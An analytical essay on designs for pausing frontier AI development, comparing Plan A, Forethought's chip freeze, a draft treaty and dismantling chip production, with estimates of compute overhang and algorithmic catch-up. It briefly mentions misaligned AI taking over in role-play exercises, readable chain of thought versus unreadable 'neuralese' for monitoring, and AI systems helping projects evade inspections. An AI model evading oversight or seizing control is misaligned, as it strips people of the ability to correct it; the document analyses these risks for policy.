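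He nevertheless thinks a large group of countries could use compute controls to prevent catastrophically dangerous AI for at least a few years. Those years would also be the most valuable, because safety researchers could deal with the easier problems first.

Carlsmith estimates that a small reduction in the risk from misaligned AI would justify another year of delay. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, another year of delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower threshold applies to people who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival, and the higher one to people who count only those alive today. He thinks safety research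 could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

This calculation assumes that governments can start and stop a pause rationally, so it leaves out the risk of collapse. Suppose an extra year brings a 5 percent chance of collapse, and a collapse would add 20 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The year then has to reduce the risk by one additional percentage point to be worthwhile. Safety research might well achieve that reduction early in a pause, but it might not once the easy problems are solved and more chips have piled up.

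Carlsmith accepts that overhang could harm a society that has not adapted to the AI progress built up during a pause. He worries more that international restraint would concentrate power in dangerous ways, or that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states. Even so, he supports serious efforts to make restraint possible and thinks even temporary success could help significantly.

### Does a surge only show that the pause failed?

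Some defenders of a pause reject the objection altogether. One reader who answered Bostrom's list point by point wrote that an explosive restart would result from a failed pause. In this reader's view, a successful pause would also stop progress in compute and algorithms, and would last until there was a consensus on safety. The reader added that the possibility that a pause might fail doesn't make it any safer to go faster.

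The reply is right about what governments should aim for. In Bostrom's example, hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, and a broader ban would avoid much of that problem. But any pause that governments attempt may fail, and calling the surge a failure doesn't make it less likely.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if a pause holds and 70 percent if it collapses. If the risk without a pause is 50 percent, a pause is worth attempting as long as its chance of collapse is below two in three. If the risk without a pause is 20 percent, the chance of collapse has to be below one in six. Friedman reports a roughly 48 percent chance of collapse or serious impairment for Plan A, which would be acceptable in the first case and much too high in the second.

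The reader also argues that a failed pause is still no worse than going faster. That would answer the objection if it were true, but in the example a collapse raises the risk above what it would have been without a pause. To show that the claim is true in reality, defenders would have to show that the safety work from the pause makes up for the faster restart. This would be easier if the ban also covered chips and algorithms, because less would build up during the pause, but governments might find such a ban harder to agree on and enforce.

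## The case for limiting what builds up during the pause

The argument against long pauses assumes that resources for developing AI keep building up during the pause. If the world's stock of AI chips stayed flat, developers would have roughly the same hardware whether a pause collapsed after one year or ten. Governments could then use the extra nine years for safety work without giving developers more chips for the restart. They would still have to choose what to stop, and the main proposals differ on this.

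| Design | Chips during the pause | New algorithms | What developers could use at once after a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Grow quickly | Public, but regulators can forbid their use | A far larger stock of chips, plus the forbidden algorithms |
| Forethought's alternative | Stay level, with no new chip factories | Come into use slowly | Roughly the chips they had at the start |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Inspectors track them and may cap production | Mostly illegal | Old and new chips, but few new methods |
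| Dismantling chip production | Shrink as chips wear out | Depends on the version | A small, ageing stock of chips |

### Bigger models or better algorithms

Plan A relies on hardware scaling in the expectation that bigger models will be safer than new kinds of model. Today's leading models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and people and other AI systems can check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. A more efficient design might reason in internal numbers that nobody can read directly, which researchers call neuralese. A developer with a fixed supply of chips has more reason to switch to such a design than one with plenty of chips, which can keep the readable design and make it bigger.

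Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, defended this choice in a July 2026 interview with Rodriguez, published by 80,000 Hours as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He suspects that making a familiar model larger adds only a little risk, and that much of the danger of misalignment comes from qualitative changes, such as a new way of training that could break the methods researchers use to align and control AI.

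Spare compute would also help developers bear what Kokotajlo calls safety taxes. Suppose researchers find an alignment method that works well but needs ten times as much compute. At Plan A's early growth rate, the stock of chips would grow tenfold in about 17 months, and developers could then adopt the method without falling behind. With a fixed stock, the method would slow them down by a factor of ten. The advantage of a growing stock shrinks later in the plan, because at the slower growth rate projected from 2034, a tenfold increase would take about five years.

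Forethought agrees that hardware scaling is probably the safer way to raise capabilities while the agreement holds, and calls this "a big deal". But it leans towards software scaling, in which governments would ban new AI computing capacity and new chip factories, then let developers introduce better algorithms slowly.

Although better algorithms can also speed up an intelligence explosion, Kokotajlo argues that the collapse of a ban on new chips would be safer than the collapse of Plan A because chips take a long time to build. If Plan A failed, developers could immediately combine unrestricted research with the chips they had accumulated. If a ban on new chips failed, they could order more, but they would have to wait for factories to make them and for builders to finish the data centres. Meanwhile, governments could try to restore the agreement.

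Software scaling would bring neuralese sooner, but Forethought thinks researchers will eventually have to learn to align systems that use it. Under Plan A, researchers would have help from highly capable AI with readable reasoning. Under the alternative, their AI assistants would be weaker, but governments would find it easier to go slowly and stop when necessary. The better choice therefore depends on how likely the agreement is to fail.

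The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, and Kokotajlo called software scaling "a very reasonable alternative" that he would be very happy with. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a version called "Plan A*", which would restrict compute heavily and let algorithms improve. The commenter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

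The case for restricting chips holds even if an intelligence explosion is not close. One reader of Forethought's critique doubted that current language models would soon cause one, but pointed out that they are funding an enormous build-up of compute. If somebody later discovered a better approach to AI, those chips would already be available for it. The reader therefore thought policy should focus on chips and the factories that make them.

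### Destroying the chips if the agreement fails

Plan A acknowledges that its stockpile is dangerous. As a safeguard, it proposes mutually assured compute destruction, which would let the United States and China destroy each other's new data centres if the agreement breaks down. This is meant to return both countries to roughly the hardware they had before the deal. According to Forethought, each country would also keep a reserve of compute, about as large as its pre-deal stock, that its rival could not threaten.

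Under the plan, China and the United States could each disable the other's chips remotely, because the chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a coded message from the rival country. Each country would also build its new data centres where the other could seize them, America in a country such as Mongolia and China in a country such as Canada. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips before letting an enemy capture them.

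Placing the data centres abroad is meant to make this less likely to start a war. A Chinese missile attack on data centres just outside Washington could easily lead to one, but seizing a remote site in Mongolia might not. Kokotajlo is not committed to these countries and thinks others might volunteer in return for money, part-ownership of the data centres or more influence over AI.

The idea resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal in which rival powers deter each other from racing by threatening to disable dangerous AI projects. After a co-author of that proposal complained that Plan A didn't mention it, the AI Futures Project agreed to add a citation.

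Forethought doubts governments would detect a violation in time. If an intelligence explosion could finish within days, a warning that took several days might come too late. A country that broke the agreement could also have millions of expert-level AI systems helping it avoid detection. Forethought suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to help anyone evade detection, though researchers would need exceptions to test and strengthen the inspections.

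Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish records of what their research data centres are doing as it happens. Auditors who visited once a month could miss several weeks of dangerous work, and a small team of officials might not understand what it saw. If the records were public, rival companies, foreign governments and independent scientists could raise the alarm. Accurate records would shorten the delay in spotting dangerous work, but somebody would still have to recognise that a new experiment was dangerous. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something they should have stopped.

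Even with good warning, governments might not act fast enough. A country that planned to break the agreement could prepare to defend its data centres, so Forethought suggests keeping its armed forces far from them. The problem is harder if more than two powers have advanced AI. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within China's reach but not America's. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy them. Kokotajlo thinks either the remote shutdown or the physical seizure might be enough alone, but he expects difficult negotiations over who gets the power to use them.

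Forethought worries most about whether governments would be willing to destroy the data centres. Fear of retaliation, which discourages attacks in nuclear deterrence, could here discourage a country from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the agreement and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return.

China would also lose ground relative to the United States. Under Plan A, it would have more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both countries fell back on their reserves. The punishment would therefore leave China further behind just when it most needed to keep up with a rival that had started racing.

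Forethought concludes that each side would have to destroy most of the other's physical economy, not just its data centres. If the factories survived, the country that broke the agreement could soon make more chips, and any surviving robots could build more factories. Forethought doubts that politicians would agree to this destruction, given that Nvidia has already successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips.

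Forethought thinks one possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. It would also give AI systems control over powerful weapons under an agreement meant to keep humans in control of AI.

Kokotajlo replied that governments should have a lot to lose by destroying each other's compute, because otherwise they might do it over a trade dispute. He said they should do it only to prevent something even worse, and use diplomacy or tariffs for smaller risks. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the agreement has no actual procedures for making decisions, which would make it harder for governments to agree on which kind of risk they faced.

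Kokotajlo accepts that the threat could fail. If alignment research has made real progress and a new American president lets companies start building superintelligence, other governments might think it will probably be safe and decide not to wreck their own economies to stop it. Kokotajlo still considers this better than the present situation, because the world would have had several more years to prepare and other governments would hold back only if the risk looked fairly low.

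That last point assumes governments would judge the risk accurately. They would have a strong reason to persuade themselves it was low, because the alternative would be ruinously expensive. The cost would also rise as more of the economy came to depend on AI. Mutually assured compute destruction is therefore most believable in the early years, when there are relatively few extra chips to destroy, and becomes less believable as the stockpile grows.

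### Which choice is easier to reverse

Forethought argues that governments should begin with software scaling because they could change their minds later. Nobody yet knows whether countries could destroy data centres quickly, whether inspectors could eliminate secret projects or whether neuralese will prove too difficult to align. If governments restricted chips first and found software progress too dangerous, they could build more chips and switch to hardware scaling, although this would take time. If they built the chips first and found that threatening to destroy data centres did not work, they would have to persuade companies and voters to give up hugely valuable data centres and factories.

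Kokotajlo argues similarly for the opposite choice, because governments can destroy a data centre but cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. If a new method brings AI close to improving itself without human help, a ban on using that method is hard to enforce.

Both arguments identify a real problem. Chips can be removed, but giving them up is politically difficult, while knowledge is almost impossible to remove. Forethought's argument is stronger if governments introduce algorithms slowly enough to notice a dangerous trend before it goes too far. It is weaker if one discovery could cause a sudden jump, because no later decision about chips would undo it.

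The risk of secret projects is another reason to prefer hardware scaling. Someone who steals an algorithm can run it on any suitable computer, but someone who steals a data centre design still has to build the data centre. The AI Futures Project said in the comments on its announcement that limiting such leaks was one of its main reasons for relying on compute.

The scenario's secret Chinese project has computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, 400 times as many. If the world's stock then grew a hundredfold and the secret project could not add to its own, the ratio would rise to 40,000 to one. If the world stopped making chips, the ratio would stay at 400 to one, and each leaked algorithm would help the secret project progress.

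Forethought suggests several ways to reduce this danger. Companies could improve their security, favour algorithms that work only with enormous amounts of compute, and design their software and chips together so that a stolen program would run very inefficiently on other hardware. These measures would help, but they would limit which algorithms developers could use.

Kokotajlo himself gives a reason not to exaggerate the threat from secret projects. If a secret project with a tiny share of the world's chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could probably do it in a few months without a pause. Anyone who fears small secret projects this much should worry even more about an unrestricted race. But if progress depends heavily on compute, small projects are less dangerous and governments have more time to find them.

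Restrictions on chips may also be easier to enforce than restrictions on algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, mostly because they sit in giant data centres or appear in sales records. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement illustrated the difficulty with algorithms by imagining an Indian company that publishes a method that supposedly only makes its AI more pleasant to use. In this scenario, academics soon tell American officials that the AI also seems smarter, but the Europeans and two American companies have probably copied the method before the officials' talks with Indian regulators get anywhere. The commenter doubted that this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

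### How much a freeze on chips would slow progress

A member of the AI Futures Project used the group's forecasting model to estimate the effect of stopping compute growth. In the model, with Kokotajlo's settings and no freeze, AI automated coding in 2030 and superintelligence followed about 16 months later. When compute for training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027, AI did not automate coding until 2039, and superintelligence took well over five more years.

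The freeze has such a large effect because developers use chips both to train bigger AI models and to test new algorithms. In the model, researchers with ten times the compute for experiments can do about 2.5 times as much effective research. Compute for experiments currently about triples each year, while the human workforce roughly doubles. In a simplified calculation, compute accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort and people account for most of the rest.

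Without new chips, algorithmic progress would therefore slow gradually towards 30 percent of its normal speed, and might average about half its normal speed over the first twelve years. Losing the gains from ever larger training runs would halve the overall rate again. AI would then advance at about a quarter of its normal pace, so automated coding would take twelve years to reach instead of three.

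The result depends heavily on when the freeze begins. In a second run, compute stopped growing at the start of 2029, and AI automated coding in March 2031, only about a year later than without a freeze. Companies keep their existing chips during a freeze, and by 2029 they had more of them and were much closer to automating coding. Even so, the late freeze lengthened the step to superintelligence from 16 months to about four years.

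The nine-year estimate of the delay may already be out of date. In the July interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo gave a median forecast of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research. Automated coding would come before that, so a freeze at the start of 2027 would begin less than two years before automated coding, compared with three years in the first run. The delay would probably be between the delays in the two runs.

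The estimates also assume that governments permanently stop all growth in compute, so they do not show how fast AI would advance after a collapse. But they suggest that restricting chips could slow AI considerably, even if researchers were still free to improve algorithms.

Limiting how developers use compute would not have the same effect as limiting how many chips exist. The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises in which players start from something like Plan A. In one, the players sharply restricted the compute that developers could use for AI but did not require them to publish their research. Few people could work with the AI systems, so alignment research progressed slowly. After a couple of years, a new administration removed the limits, developers raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over.

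Kokotajlo recalled this kind of outcome happening roughly twice. The exercises reflect what the players thought was plausible, so they are weak evidence about how often a real pause would fail this way. But they show how a badly designed compute limit could lead to little safety progress during a pause and a fast restart after it.

### A treaty that restricts chips and research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict both compute and algorithms. The reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that anyone who built superhuman AI with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe. On this view, governments should stop raising capabilities altogether rather than look for a safer way to raise them.

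The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could still run older models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors and could use only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to find all larger groups and move them into declared facilities.

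Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would let factories keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track them. Its Executive Council could limit annual production to stop countries from stockpiling chips for a breakout, while leaving room to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses. But the limit would be optional, and either the United States or China could block it. Without a limit, hardware could still build up.

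The treaty has stricter rules for chipmaking machines than for the chips themselves. A country could normally buy AI chips from another member, but would need approval from the whole Executive Council to buy the machines. Chips usually last only a few years, whereas a factory can keep making them for much longer. The drafters worry that a country might join the treaty, build its own chip industry and then leave.

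Limits on training would become less effective if algorithms kept improving. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of roughly three each year. At that pace, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in about a week without permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

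The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training large models outside monitored facilities, better ways of making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Officials would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, climate modelling or robots for particular jobs, could continue.

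To enforce these rules, inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people may be critical to advanced AI. Governments might be able to track many of them, but a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be harder to find.

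If the treaty collapsed, developers would have fewer new algorithms than under Plan A, but they would still have the chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. A run a thousand times larger would take about four months. The drafters acknowledge that this might leave other countries too little time to respond to a breakout. They accept the risk because they think inspections could work and do not want to lose the benefits of existing AI.

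### Dismantling the chip industry

Some people would remove the chips as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed that governments dismantle much of the AI chip industry in both China and America's allies. They would destroy many existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the most advanced lithography machines, which print tiny circuits onto silicon. They would also destroy the equipment for making those machines and split up the teams that know how to use it. The commenter thought developers would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again.

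China's experience suggests that rebuilding would be slow. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and another commenter estimated that China began trying to build one around 2019. Reuters reported that former ASML engineers in China completed a prototype in 2025, but the government did not expect it to make working chips until 2028. On that timeline, the effort would take nearly a decade, even with experienced engineers and strong state support. A country that had recently dismantled a working industry might rebuild faster, because many of the people who ran it would still be alive.

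The AI Futures Project replied that the proposal was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but worried about secret projects. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage because everyone else would have far more. If governments had destroyed most of the world's compute, the same chips might let a secret project take the lead. By 2040, that project could have improved its algorithms enough to be only a few years from automating AI research.

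The commenter was less worried because AI chips often fail after about five years of use, and a secret project would struggle to replace them. The commenter also thought spies would have at least a 70 percent chance of discovering the project. Even if the project built a very capable AI, there would be few data centres and robots for it to take over. Under Plan A, such an AI might capture some of the enormous computing and robot industries that the agreement had allowed to grow.

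Dismantling the industry would be expensive. The commenter first guessed that it would cause a stock market crash at most twice as large as Plan A's initial crash, then raised the estimate to between 2 and 3.3 times as large after another reader objected. Some versions would also affect ordinary computers. One reader suggested shutting down enough advanced chip production to return new technology to roughly its 2005 level.

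Governments could take the less drastic step of banning research into better chips. Another commenter thought a decades-long pause might do net harm if chips kept improving. If governments instead let the stock of chips shrink as hidden ones failed or were found, they could later restart AI development with less compute than when the pause began. The limited chip supply would then slow an intelligence explosion even if no agreement remained in force.

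The drawback is that researchers would have less capable AI to study and fewer AI assistants to help them. One reader therefore thought dismantling the industry would do some good but might achieve much less than Plan A. The original commenter hoped that a century without advanced AI would give the great powers time to become as friendly as France and Germany are now. If the ban failed after five years, the great powers would have had little time to become friendlier, and most of the protection would come from the years needed to rebuild the factories.

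## How much compute and algorithmic knowledge a halt would leave unused

In its figures for Plan A, Forethought assumes that the world's AI compute grows fivefold a year. Recent growth has been slower. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents by peak speed. Its *AI Chip Sales* counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 H100s because it can perform about 2.3 times as many operations a second.

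The total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, but growth may be slowing. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in October 2026 that the computing power chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's figure for 2023 was roughly sixfold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

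The table shows how many times larger the stock would be after pauses of different lengths.

| Growth during the pause | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 3.3 times | 36 times | 150,000 times |
| 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 times | 16 times | 9,500 times |
| Spending on chips stays level | 1.8 times | 4 times | 34 times |

The bottom row assumes that the stock was growing 2.5-fold a year before the pause and that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year, the historical rate according to Epoch AI. The stock still grows quickly because chips from the last year before the pause make up 60 percent of the stock at the start of the pause, and companies keep buying at least that many each year. The rows don't account for chips wearing out. If every chip failed after five years, the 34-fold growth in the bottom row would fall to 26-fold.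 The other rows would hardly change, because nearly all the chips would be new.

The ten-year figures in the top two rows are hard to believe. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, and the big cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70 percent a year. Ten more years at that pace would bring annual spending to about $200 trillion, roughly twice what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks the recent growth in compute cannot last unless AI transforms the economy, and a pause would make that less likely. Plan A projects faster growth because it assumes that the AI systems it permits will transform the economy.

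### Would companies keep buying chips?

In May 2026, the investor Peter McCluskey estimated on his blog, Bayesian Investor, how a pause would affect the economy, partly because he was concerned about his own AI shares. In his scenario, an international agency sharply restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. He assumes that spending on training falls by 90 percent at first. This makes compute cheaper, so customers use more of it to run existing models.

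In McCluskey's middle case, revenue in the fast-growing part of the AI industry falls from $930 billion in 2027 to $911 billion in 2028. Without a pause, it would have reached $1.52 trillion that year. Revenue then grows by a third in 2029, to $1.22 trillion, so the industry is larger at the end of the pause than at the start, but half as large as it would have been. McCluskey calls some of his assumptions fairly arbitrary.

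Chip sales could fall much further than AI revenue. A company whose revenue stays level can serve its customers with the chips it already has, including those it no longer needs for training. In McCluskey's model, semiconductor companies immediately lose 56 percent of their stock market value, and a year later they are still down by half. Such a fall would make new factories harder to finance, but it does not mean factories would halve their output, because share prices reflect many years of expected profits.

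McCluskey also tries compute growth rates of 40 and 80 percent a year, and a middle case that slows from 63 to 40 percent by 2040. These are estimates of how fast supply could grow with unlimited demand, not forecasts for a pause. Even so, they are far below 2.5-fold growth a year, an increase of 150 percent. At 40 percent a year, the stock would grow about 2.7-fold in three years and 29-fold in ten, a little less than with level spending.

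Demand for new chips would recover once other customers had absorbed the chips freed from training. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Suppose they used 45 percent and, like the example company in Larsen and Dean's proposal, devoted 64 percent of that to capabilities research. Cutting that research by 90 percent would then free about a quarter of the world's chips. To absorb them, other uses would have to grow by about a third, which would take four months at the recent rate.

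Some evidence suggests that customers would want these chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla's estimate that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than supply. The price of renting AI chips also rose about 30 percent in early 2026. But customers have been buying access to models that keep getting better, and demand might grow more slowly if the models stopped improving.

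A later pause would probably reduce chip sales more. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, their combined share of the world's compute rises from 20 percent to about 80 percent within five years. Under the same assumptions about research, a pause at that point would free nearly half of the world's chips. At the recent growth rate, other uses would take about eight months to absorb them.

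The build-up also depends on lenders and investors. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Companies that spend more than they bring in need outside money, which lenders and investors might stop providing if a pause looked likely to last. If everyone expected a restart in two years, much as investors do in McCluskey's scenario, companies would have more reason to keep building.

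For a three-year pause with no limit on chips, growth of 4-fold to 16-fold therefore seems more plausible than the hundredfold growth under Plan A. By Forethought's formula, an intelligence explosion that would otherwise take a year would take two to four and a half months, compared with two weeks under Plan A. That is still fast, but governments would have more time to respond.

### Chips that serve customers are part of the overhang

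Most of these chips would stay in use during a pause, running models that answer questions, write software and recommend videos. Owners could still switch their chips to training if the pause collapsed, but they would lose the income from their existing customers. A developer that rents its chips might have to outbid those customers.

Chips in use when a halt ends may be ready for advanced AI work sooner than idle ones, because they already have power, cooling and network connections. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming installation takes three months. A government measuring the overhang would therefore have to count every chip capable of training or running advanced AI, whether idle or in use.

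Counting chips can also understate how much AI labour they could supply. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If AI agents did most of the research after a restart, the number of agents could matter as much as the size of the largest training run.

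### How much researchers could invent with few chips

A limit on compute would also restrict the experiments that researchers use to find better algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute investigated how much this would matter. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about pauses in 2023.) He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. From the original papers, he estimated how many operations the experiments took and how fast the researchers' hardware was.

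Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible even if each project had been limited to the number of operations OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. About half would also have been possible with no more than eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The transformer shows how little hardware a major invention can need. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At the speed its drafters assume, those chips could repeat all the transformer paper's experiments in about 40 minutes.

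Other innovations need many chips but little training. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations, often because they produced the same mathematical result more efficiently. One of them, ZeRO, spreads the training of a large model across many chips. Its inventors tested it on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, so a cap on hardware would have blocked it, but a cap on operations would not have.

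Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, much of the later testing at larger scale and everything that companies kept secret, so they may understate how effective caps would be. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would use them more carefully and look for ideas that take little compute to test. The study also covers only pretraining, although much recent progress has come from later stages of training.

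Caps may become more effective as research requires more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of training, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ operations in 2028, the most the treaty would allow for a single training run.

The number of innovations that fit under a cap is also a poor measure of their value. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This is compatible with Barnett's finding. The transformer took little compute to invent, but researchers needed much larger experiments to see how valuable it was.

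### How quickly a small project could reach a frozen frontier

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner Carlsmith's secret project could catch up with a paused leader. If the compute needed to match the leader's best model halves every *h* months, a project with a share *s* of the leader's compute catches up after *h* × log₂(1/*s*) months. A project with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 3.3 halvings, and one with a hundredth needs about 6.6.

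Carlsmith's halving time of eight months is the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Their 2025 successor study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, suggests faster progress. Its main method found that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A more direct method gave a median factor of 10, but individual results ranged from 2 to 400, and the study calls this method "quite unreliable".

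Other estimates vary almost as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its much higher figure by giving some capability levels more weight than others. The Epoch AI article gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

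| How fast the compute requirement falls | Catch-up with a tenth of the compute | Catch-up with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 13 months (compute held fixed) | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| Halves every 8 months (2024 estimate) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Sixfold a year (2025 successor) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Tenfold a year (Epoch AI writer's guess) | 1 year | 2 years |

The slowest rate comes from research into what happens when training runs stop growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern features from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together with estimates from other papers, these experiments explained less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

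Most of the rest seems to come from a few inventions that save more compute as models get bigger. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design for language models, at about 10¹⁵ operations, and about 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. In earlier studies, the growing benefit of one old invention could therefore have looked like a steady supply of new ones.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses these results to compare growing and fixed compute. With the training runs companies actually carried out, efficiency improved about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have improved only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that slower progress came from the transformer, so progress during a pause could be even slower without another invention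 as important.

These results are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues used experiments of at most about 10¹⁸ operations to estimate gains at 10²³, and did not study the later stages of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning ever larger training runs. If a pause prevented those runs, they might look for algorithms that work well on small computers.

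Other effects of a pause could speed up or slow down progress. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if fewer people work on capabilities and they have less compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which, if compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. The model excludes the possibility that AI systems could keep improving rapidly through software alone. If they could, automated research might more than make up for the shortage of chips.

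A project that is catching up can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This can greatly reduce the compute needed to match a level that someone else has already reached. In one early example, researchers kept 97 percent of a language model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. But distillation does not take the leader beyond its own best model. Estimates that include it may therefore be a good guide to how fast a secret project could catch up, but exaggerate how far the leaders could advance after a pause collapses.

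### How much algorithmic progress would stay unused

If a pause limits only the size of training runs, developers can use new algorithms in smaller runs as soon as they find them. Their models improve during the pause, so less of that progress is left for a surge afterward. If governments forbid any increase in capabilities, all the new methods go unused. After three years, they would make training about 7 times as efficient at the slowest rate in the table and about 23 times as efficient at the 2024 rate.

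Together with 4-fold to 16-fold growth in chips, this would let developers train as if they had about 30 to 350 times as much compute. That is much less than the roughly 4,000-fold increase in the corrected calculation from the LessWrong discussion. At the tenfold rate, however, the unused methods alone would provide a thousandfold increase.

A limit on the size of training runs could still hide some of the value of new algorithms. Forethought gives the example of a method that makes training 3 times as efficient at today's scale but might make it 100 times as efficient in much larger runs. Slow progress under the limit would then understate how much developers could gain once the limit ended, though they would need time to find out which methods worked at full scale.

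### Restricting one input can leave more of another

A forum post, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, explains how a partial pause could speed up a later intelligence explosion. Its model adds up progress, in orders of magnitude, on three inputs: training spending, computing power per dollar, and software efficiency. Each input can improve only up to a fixed limit, and the explosion begins when their combined progress reaches a certain level.

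Suppose developers are six orders of magnitude short of that level and would normally get three from compute and three from software. If a pause stops software progress but lets compute grow, all six have to come from compute, and the explosion starts with three more orders of magnitude of software improvement available. If the pause stops compute growth instead, three more orders of magnitude of compute are left to build. The total remaining progress is the same in both cases, but AI researchers could probably improve software much faster than companies could build chips and data centres.

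The extra compute also provides more AI researchers, because developers can use the hardware from a training run to run copies of the finished model. In the post's example, investment before the explosion grows three times faster, which has a similar effect to pausing software. This raises the explosion's top speed from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. If the calculation includes the extra AI researchers, the top speed rises from 24 to 52.

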